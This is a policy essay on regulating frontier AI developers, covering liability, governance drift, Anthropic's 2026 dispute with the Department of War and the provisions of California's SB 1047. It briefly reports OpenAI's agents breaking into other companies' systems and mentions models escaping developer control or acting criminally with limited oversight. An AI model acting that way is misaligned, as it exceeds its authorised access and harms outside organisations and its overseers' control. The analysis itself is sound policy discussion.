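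The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) when the threat of lawsuits fails to make companies careful. A company cannot pay for harm larger than its assets, so it has no financial reason to worry about the excess. It also has less reason to be careful if victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has assets of $50 billion. Its new model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a precaution costing $2 billion would remove that risk. The expected damage is $10 billion, so to society the precaution is worth five times what it costs. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. If it looks only at its own finances, it will skip the precaution. The threat of a lawsuit would make the precaution worthwhile for the company only if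 it had more than $200 billion in assets.

This argument is now weaker for moderately large accidents, because the largest developers are rich enough to pay for them. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would cover a judgment of $100 billion, though compensation does not help people who have died. Those assets would not cover a harm of $1 trillion, and a smaller developer could pay far less. Anthropic's market value is much higher than its cash, but a company cannot count on selling shares to pay victims, because the share price would probably collapse after the accident.

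Liability is also hard to prove. Relatives of people killed in a deliberately caused epidemic might have to show that a particular model helped the attacker, and only the developer would hold the records they need. Mandatory incident reports and audits would make this easier, so regulation can strengthen liability as well as make up for its limits.

Another reason Shavell gave for preferring liability is that companies often know more about their risks than regulators do. This is plainly true of AI developers. A regulator has to decide which precautions to require before an accident, whereas a court can ask afterward what the company knew. Amodei wants both regulation and liability. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety, but also opposes any regulation that would weaken liability. Mowshowitz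 agrees on both points.

### How structures built for safety erode

Hart and Zingales also argue that takeovers can make a company less careful than its founders intended, a process they call amoral drift. In their example, a "clean" company gives up some profit to avoid harming people. A bidder offers its shareholders more than the current share price and plans to recover the money by running the company in a "dirty" way.

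A shareholder who dislikes the harm may still accept the bid. Suppose she would gain $1,000 by selling but would willingly give up $20,000 to prevent the damage. If the outcome depended on her alone, she would refuse. But in a company with many shareholders, her chance of deciding the outcome might be one in 10,000. Refusing would then be worth an expected $2 to her and would cost her $1,000. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins even though most of them would have preferred the company not to cause the damage.

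Directors who want to keep control anticipate a takeover bid and adopt the more profitable strategy themselves. Many also believe that the law requires them to maximize shareholder value, so the company can shift toward that strategy even without a bidder.

Anthropic has some protection from both causes. Its status as a public benefit corporation allows its directors to give up profit, and its founders' special share makes a hostile takeover very difficult. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that such defenses are aimed at the wrong people, and that the greater concern is "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own part of the company and are essential to it. An ordinary shareholder who disagrees with the board can sell, but if most of the researchers disagree, they can leave together. A company that rents its computers from a large investor may also be unable to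 operate if that investor cuts off access. Sam Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI would be unable to operate without Microsoft's servers.

Owning shares also changes what employees want. People on a fixed salary usually prefer a stable employer, because they may lose their jobs if a risky plan fails and gain little if it succeeds. Shares let them gain from success. The chapter notes that OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, which made its employees' holdings far more valuable. It suggests that this helped bring Altman back after the board dismissed him in 2023, though it acknowledges that its account of those events is speculative.

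The chapter also discusses some ways to reduce the pressure:

- A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety goals over three years. Someone independent would have to judge whether it had, perhaps a body like Anthropic's trust. Dangers that appear ten years later would have no effect on the award.
- It could borrow through bonds that it need not repay if it keeps to its social purpose, and pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares. But few investors want such bonds.

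Anthropic now has far more cash than the startups the paper discusses, so it could pay its staff more in cash and less in shares. It would still have to compete for staff with rivals that offer shares.

The chapter also argues that lawsuits are unlikely to keep the Long-Term Benefit Trust to its purpose, because those entitled to sue the trustees have little reason to do so over a decision that is unsafe but profitable. It ends by advising citizens who believe AI poses a serious threat not to leave the problem to private arrangements.

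Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, came to a similar conclusion soon after the crisis at OpenAI. The magazine Board Agenda reported in December 2023 that he thought a watertight defense against amoral drift might be possible but that "no corporate planner has come up with one". He thought independent directors were not enough, because a director with no financial reason to ignore safety may also have no strong reason to pursue it. He suggested incentives tied to the social goal and outside scrutiny of board decisions. He thought good corporate governance could help for a time, but that only governments could deal with catastrophic risk in the long run. A board that waited until AI was out of control would be too late to switch it off.

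These arguments show that a structure can erode, but not that it must or how quickly. Employees sometimes counteract this erosion, as Anthropic's recruits do when they choose the company for its safety practices. In September 2026, one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. But people who leave over safety may make the erosion worse, since those who stay are likely to be less worried.

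### The need for a public mandate

Even a company that never drifted and always judged risks correctly would be making decisions for people who had not chosen it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it down. The objection applies even if Amodei was sincere.

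The argument's first premise is that some decisions about AI impose serious risks on everyone or change how everyone lives. Its second is that people should have a say in such decisions through representatives they can remove. The purpose of Anthropic's trustees is to benefit humanity, but nobody outside the company's structure can vote them out. If both premises are right, a legislature or an agency answerable to it should set the limits, even if the trustees would have chosen the same ones.

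Altman and Brockman accept part of this. They wrote in November that society "must answer" the question of how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) should exceed human intelligence. But they didn't describe any vote, law or public body through which society could answer it.

Voters and legislators can decide how safe AI should be even if they know too little about it to design the tests, just as they can decide how safe flying should be without designing aircraft. Legislators can set the acceptable level of risk and leave specialists to measure it, provided some of those specialists do not work for the developers. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that there must be AI expertise the companies do not own.

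A public mandate does not guarantee strict rules, though. Americans elected a president who opposes strict regulation, and in November 2026 they also elected a Congress whose Democratic leaders want more of it. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, saw the midterm vote as a sign that voters were unhappy about AI. Cohen expected the administration to veto whatever Congress passed. The argument addresses only who should decide the rules. It is also incomplete because AI affects the whole world, and most of the people affected cannot vote in American elections.

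Some people worry more about giving governments this power. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that AI might soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments. He wants the government to be able to block a model only for specified risks, with protection against political favoritism. He also wants AI companies to divide power internally more than other companies do, and gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example. On this view, corporate structure remains useful after the law takes effect because it can act as a check on a government that misuses its powers.

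### How developers came to ask for rules

In May 2024, two former OpenAI directors used their experience on the board to argue for regulation. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) said they had joined with cautious hopes for the company's unusual structure, in which a non-profit controlled a profit-making subsidiary. They concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They thought that if any company could have governed itself successfully, it was OpenAI. They had lost the dispute over Altman, which gives them a reason to blame the structure, but they had also seen from the inside how it worked.

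Amodei moved towards binding rules more gradually. He explained in June 2026 that two or three years earlier nobody had known quite what form the worst risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. In Anthropic's own safety framework, requirements that turned out to matter little could take up most of the effort, but a company can rewrite its framework much more easily than a legislature can amend a law. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, partly so that the reports they required would help lawmakers write more precise rules later.

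By June, Amodei thought the time for binding rules had come. He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cybersecurity abilities had convinced him that the risks were no longer speculative. He proposed a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Government agencies or licensed private testers would check models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and for the ability to automate AI research, which could make those dangers worse. The government could stop or reverse a release if the results were bad enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said his proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

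His essay of 30 November extended the proposal from release to development. Stanton reported that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and that the government could block either. This matters because a model can cause harm before any customer has access to it, as the Hugging Face breach had shown. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists the five principles as risk assessments, mandatory tests, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a much more capable model helps to build its successors, and limits on the overall pace of progress. The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days unless an agency extended it, and companies could still use the model for safety work during that time.

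The government would control the pace by blocking models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei preferred this to a cap on computing power but did not suggest any thresholds, leaving the hardest part of the proposal to whichever agency has to set them.

OpenAI changed position faster. On 9 September, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". The company asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before adjourning in December, including common testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity requirements and incident reports. It also asked for mandatory evaluations of models before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Until Congress acted, OpenAI would support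 state laws. NDTV reported that it endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously lobbied against.

The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that OpenAI attributed its change of mind to the recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI's own agents had also recently broken into other companies' systems, and lawmakers were already discussing a response, which gave the company a less flattering reason to call for rules.

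Altman and Brockman may have meant the common standards they proposed in November to add to such a law, since their post did not withdraw the September request. But if companies only agree on a standard, they can still gain by breaking it. In the example with two developers, each still earns 15 more by going fast unless someone can detect and punish the breach.

### Whether the leaders would benefit too much

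Critics close to the White House say that Anthropic and OpenAI want rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. The two companies could benefit from such rules, and they also know best how to word a law that suits them.

Their main reply is that the rules would cover only the largest developers. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. OpenAI also wants to cover only a handful of companies and opposes using the rules to restrict open models, which anyone can download and adapt. These limits would protect most small companies, but they would help a well-funded newcomer less, because it would face the full requirements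 just as it became a serious rival.

Other critics suspect the companies of wanting rules that are too weak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on AI and law, praised Amodei's November essay but said that Anthropic's lobbyists had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that did little of what the essay proposed. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which studies where AI development may lead, fear that government tests would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams reported. They think nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model will become dangerous. If they are right, Amodei's comparison with aircraft is too optimistic, because aviation inspectors know much more about what makes an aircraft crash.

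A rule is not bad just because developers would benefit from it. In the earlier example, a good rule raises each developer's profit from 40 to 50 and saves outsiders 60. But a bad rule could also raise their profits, by keeping out a third developer while the first two continued to go fast. Lawmakers can distinguish the two by asking whether a rule would make the leading companies change what they do. They also have good reason not to let those companies write the details. To test Anthropic's intentions, Bullock proposed writing the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and having the company say publicly whether it supports the bill.

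## The case against binding rules for AI developers

Many opponents of a strong federal bill trust AI companies no more than Bullock does. They expect customers to leave a careless developer, courts to make it pay for harm, and existing laws against fraud, hacking and violence to apply whatever tool an offender uses. Opponents can admit that liability has the gaps Shavell described, but they argue that legislators should compare these restraints with the rules governments would actually write, which may be poorly informed, badly aimed, costly for small firms, open to abuse and helpful to China.

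### What a regulator can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among the people who work in it. Much of it is local and soon out of date, so no central authority can collect it in time to use it. This description fits AI development well, since some of what engineers know about a model is useless a few months later.

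Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, explains why compute thresholds become outdated in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at about 400% a year, which, taken literally, makes the same computation go five times as far. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could match a model at that threshold with 2 × 10^25 operations a year later and 4 × 10^24 after two years, and the law would cover neither new model. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, so firms well behind the frontier start to exceed the threshold.

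Ball notes that many earlier thresholds would have missed reasoning models, although they were plainly at the frontier, because they gain much of their ability from further training after the main run. Developers also adjust their models almost weekly, which makes it hard to say when a changed model counts as a new one that needs new tests.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, argues in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026) that many state and federal bills wrongly treat AI as a static, uniform technology. He cites proposals in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to an AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and users may learn to ignore them along with more important notices.

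These are good objections to detailed rules, but they leave room for other kinds. Ball himself would regulate the company instead of the model, so that the rule covers everything the company builds and how it operates, even if its techniques change. Frazier recommends sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it, and better data on whether a law is working. A duty to disclose also narrows the gap where the developer knows more than the state.

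In a lawsuit over the military's use of Anthropic's models, the government's own lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If the government cannot evaluate a model it uses, it may also struggle to evaluate one that a developer wants to release.

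The evidence in that case was less bleak than the lawyers' argument. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody disputed that the department and outside cloud providers tested each new version of Anthropic's model Claude before approving it. They gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its behavior with that of other models and people. Neither these tests nor the developer's own can prove that a model has no hidden dangers. Ball accepts that researchers do not fully understand how these systems work, so everyone shares part of the regulator's disadvantage.

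### Governing uses instead of models

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that a model's safety depends largely on where and how people use it. Their example is phishing, in which an email tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The text can be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm comes from the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model. A developer could not reliably stop its model from writing such emails without also stopping it from writing normal ones. An email provider can inspect the link, so it is better placed to block the attack.

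On this view, lawmakers should punish people who use AI to commit fraud and hold hospitals that rely on AI to medical standards, but not regulate the model itself. Much of the law this requires already exists.

The argument works best for harms that are common, limited and easy to trace. Someone trying to start an epidemic may not care about a prison sentence, and punishing them afterwards would not undo the deaths. In the Hugging Face breach, there was no outside user to punish. Ball concludes that even well-designed rules on uses would not be enough. He lists safeguards that only the developer can take primary responsibility for, such as checking training data for security flaws and making a model resist attempts to bypass its protections.

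Rules on how AI is used can also be expensive, because AI has far more users than developers. California's official assessment of its rules on automated decision-making put the first-year cost at roughly $22,000 to $33,000 per business and about $835 million in total, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*. Another California proposal, AB 1018, would let people appeal automated decisions and require large users of such systems to commission audits. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* reports that, according to the state's fiscal analysis, the bill might cost public agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. SB 53, by contrast, covers roughly five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Someone who opposes regulation mainly for its cost should therefore probably prefer a narrow rule on developers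 to a broad one on uses.

### Who bears the cost

A narrow rule can still distort competition among developers. Frazier warns that high compliance costs and vague safety standards favor incumbents and so could worsen the concentration of power that Amodei fears. A team of lawyers and testers costs about the same for a company that earns $600 million as for one that earns $60 billion.

Frazier reports that startups dispute whether the revenue threshold in laws such as SB 53 spares them. Large developers could pass some of the burden on to startups through contracts.

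The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, provides some of the best evidence on how regulation affects new products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps arriving fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of supply and demand, they estimated that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. The law reached app makers everywhere at about the same time, which makes it harder to rule out other causes.

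Little of this carries over directly to frontier developers. The GDPR applied to hobbyists whose apps earned almost nothing, so even a small legal cost could make them give up. A frontier developer spends enormous sums before it has anything to sell, so legal paperwork is unlikely to decide whether it enters the market.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) is more relevant. It examined the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as placing advertisements or counting visitors. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to drop the smaller ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. AI rules could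 have a similar effect. A bank might choose an established developer with a published safety framework over a newcomer because it expects less legal trouble, even if the law exempts the newcomer.

Published cost estimates for AI laws mostly concern ordinary products. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites earlier studies that put the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act as high as €400,000 for some systems, or 17% of development costs. It warns that such costs, combined with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, encourage firms to follow the letter of the law while avoiding as much of it as they can. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) predicts that the expense will push developers to automate compliance, which would presumably make it cheaper.

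The two estimates would match for a system that cost about €2.4 million to develop. Frontier models cost at least hundreds of times as much, and the documentation and auditing work does not grow in proportion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore argues that compliance costs would be a small fraction of a frontier developer's spending.

That is probably right for the largest developers, but the incumbency argument still applies to smaller ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose compliance takes 100 people at $500,000 a year each, or $50 million a year. That equals 0.25% of AI research spending at a company that spends $20 billion a year, and 5% at one that spends $1 billion, which is enough to bring it under Anthropic's proposed framework. This wouldn't stop a well-funded newcomer, but it would be a real handicap.

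Delaying a release could cost the large developers much more than staff would. If a company expects a new model to bring in an extra $10 billion a year, holding it back for 90 days postpones about $2.5 billion in sales. Neither the GDPR studies nor the estimates for the AI Act measure this kind of cost, so they are of little use in judging a law that can block a release.

A law that required developers to monitor how their models are used, or to withdraw a model that proved dangerous, would amount to a ban on releasing open (or open-weight) models. Once a model's parameters are public, the developer often cannot monitor what people do with it, and Ball points out that others can remove its safeguards with very little computing power. A ban would hurt researchers and small companies that build on free models. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed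 the added risk, but that this could change with later models.

Lawmakers could avoid banning open models by requiring only tests before release, which developers of open models can run just as other developers can. They arguably have more reason to test, because they cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

### The lead over China

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the greatest risk was China winning the race for AI dominance, and he wanted American companies to build as fast as they could. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

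A binding rule would give China the lead only if it delayed American developers by more than their current lead. A three-month delay would leave them six months ahead if they now lead by nine months, but one month behind if they lead by two. In the second case, the world's most capable models would come from companies that American law does not reach.

The Trump administration has put this argument at the center of its policy. In January 2025 it revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, was titled *Winning the Race*, and in December Trump issued an order against state AI laws. The administration kept to this position in 2026, preferring voluntary safeguards such as the White House accord. It was firmer about its own freedom to use AI. In January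 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering his department to secure the right to "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services, promising "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

Not all Republicans oppose binding rules. In June, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which provides for incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm expects the new Democratic majorities to press for such laws but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

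Supporters of regulation would rather protect the lead by restricting exports of AI chips, as Amodei proposes. Crowell & Moring reports that Congress may do so before the new members take their seats. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests giving developers access to the latest chips only if they accept oversight, which would make compliance an advantage in the race. Some rules may also protect the lead directly. A law requiring developers to guard their models against theft would cost them money, but it would make it harder for a Chinese competitor to catch up by stealing one.

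The argument is therefore strong against long mandatory delays, particularly if the lead is short, and weak against incident reports or audits that don't delay a release. It also assumes that a country benefits from being ahead, but if a model escapes its developer's control, the developer's own country may well suffer first.

### Captured and hostile regulators

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They succeed because a few firms with a lot at stake lobby harder than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Andreessen applied the idea to AI using the economist Bruce Yandle's well-known comparison to American Prohibition. Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction, while bootleggers profited because the ban closed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's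 account, the Baptists are sincere safety campaigners, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want a government-approved cartel protected from startups and open models.

Capture is a serious risk for any agency that must recruit its experts from a handful of companies. But firms can also lobby to weaken or prevent regulation, so refusing to create an agency does not end their influence. Congress can reduce the risk of capture by paying the agency's staff well, limiting how freely they move between the agency and the companies, and publishing test results so that outsiders can check the agency's decisions.

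A regulator can also serve a president's interests instead of an industry's. A government that can block dangerous models could threaten to block those of a company it dislikes, and the company might give in without going to court. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, came close to testing this fear.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

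American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see the Defense Department's prompts or alter a model once the department had installed it. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

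That fall, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote existing laws. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or perhaps treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits.

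Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defense. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, the official who wrote the memorandum justifying it emailed Amodei a draft contract and told him, "I think we are very close here."

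More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they stayed in place, would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The free-market Cato Institute, the industry group TechNet and Ball filed or joined briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

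Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

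The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system, and the majority held that this required no malice, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). It was enough that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations. The majority also thought that the failed contract negotiations, not Anthropic's public statements, had led to the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", while Judge Neomi Rao described the model as a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

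Defenders of the department dispute that this was misuse. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a sound reason to stop buying from the supplier, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

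Lin's injunction still prevents that wider ban, but the department can exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

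Opponents of regulation can fairly cite the dispute as support for their fear. Congress wrote the older statute in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage, and an administration used it against an American company that had refused a contract term. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the appeals ruling invites more aggressive moves against disfavored contractors. The judges' reasoning could also apply beyond military purchasing. If courts defer to the government because a model is a black box, a developer would find it very hard to disprove an official's claim that its model is dangerous.

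But the government did all this without an AI safety law, so rejecting such a law would not have protected Anthropic. The wording of a law also matters. On similar facts, the government lost under a statute that required an adversary to be involved and won under one that covered any person. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A safer version would define that risk by published tests, give the developer a hearing, and end the suspension within weeks unless a court renewed it.

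Even a carefully drafted statute gives limited protection. The appeals court accepted that the department had skipped steps the statute required before a designation, but treated this as a harmless error. The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted, a question no statutory definition can settle. An agency whose head the president cannot easily dismiss would give more protection than a cabinet secretary, if the courts allow such agencies to stay independent.

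### Findings that would change the argument

The case against binding rules would be weakened most if a government test found, within days or weeks, a grave danger in a model that its developer was ready to release. Regulators would then have known something useful that the company had missed or chosen to accept. The costs would also be easier to justify because people could see the rules' benefit.

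The case against binding rules would be strengthened most if officials used a safety law to block a model for political reasons and the courts upheld the order. The Anthropic dispute does not go that far, because the surviving designation concerns the military's own supply chain and the company can still sell Claude to everyone else. An official with the power to block a release could stop those sales too.

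## California's SB 1047 and its veto

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have let the Attorney General ask a court to order a developer to withhold a dangerous model. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the bill would have become the national standard in practice, because the United States had no federal law on the subject.

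### The models and harms it covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) treated a model as a "covered model" only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Developers estimated the cost themselves, but their estimate had to be reasonable.

A company could also take on a developer's duties by fine-tuning someone else's covered model, which means training the finished model further on new data. If the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, the bill treated the result as a new covered model and the company as its developer. A start-up that spent less on fine-tuning had no duties as a developer.

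From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated both computing thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation. The agency could have lowered the 10^26 threshold as training became more efficient, but it could not have extended the bill to models that cost less than $100 million to train from scratch.

The developer's duties aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

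- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that a model helped someone create or use;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- the same level of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
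- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill left "mass casualties" undefined. It excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been responsible for harm caused by a model repeating a public textbook.

The bill also covered companies that rented out computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed. It would have required them to identify any customer who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, assess whether the customer meant to train one, and be able to shut down the customer's work.

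### What a developer had to do

Under the bill, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol", a safety framework with legal force, before training began. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut a model down, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a redacted copy.

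The developer's central duty was to take reasonable care that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If such a risk existed, the developer could not release the model, or use it internally except for training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. Before a first release, the developer had to assess the danger and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

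SB 1047 did not require developers to get government approval before releasing a model. Under the bill, the developer decided whether the risk was reasonable, and an officer at least as senior as the chief technology officer had up to 30 days after the release to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance. The bill was therefore much weaker than a licensing requirement. To stop a release beforehand, an official would have had to learn of the danger some other way and then persuade a judge.

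Several provisions of SB 1047 would have helped the state learn about safety problems. From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted material and publish a redacted report. It would also have had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. The bill would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers on safety risks from retaliation for going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, even if their warnings were about models too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

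The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, whose members could not have a financial interest in any company it oversaw. The governor would have appointed five members, including specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and legislative leaders the other four. The agency would have needed the board's approval for its computing thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance, but the board would have had no say over individual models. Members would have had little protection against political pressure, because whoever appointed them could dismiss them at will.

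SB 1047 would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $500 million of computation, the caps would have been $50 million and $150 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. But the state could have collected these fines only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had posed an imminent threat to public safety.

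### What the August amendments changed

That last condition was new. Wiener had accepted a long list of changes two weeks before the final votes, as the bill left the Assembly's appropriations committee. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains them. The table lists the main changes.

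| Subject | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" | Models behave unexpectedly, and nobody can foresee every harm |
| Civil penalties | Possible without harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Critics feared premature enforcement |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | No new criminal liability | Critics feared misuse of criminal penalties |
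| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency took over its three main tasks | Critics objected to the overhead |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent minimum cost | $10 million minimum | Protection for open-source developers |
| Tests | Specified before training | Recorded before release | Developers work out their tests as they go |
| Safety protocols and audit reports | Sent in full to the division | Published with redactions; the Attorney General can see the rest | The division no longer existed |

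The change to penalties probably weakened the bill most. A developer could have written a nearly empty protocol and ignored it without risking a fine, as long as nothing went wrong. The Attorney General could still have sought a court order, but California courts usually grant one only when someone's conduct threatens irreparable injury.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" mattered less than its critics feared. To give reasonable assurance, a developer would have needed a good argument that its model was safe, and in 2024 nobody knew how to make that argument well. Reasonable care required only what a careful company would do with the knowledge available. A few amendments made the bill stricter by allowing the agency to issue binding rules for auditors and giving the public access to the protocols.

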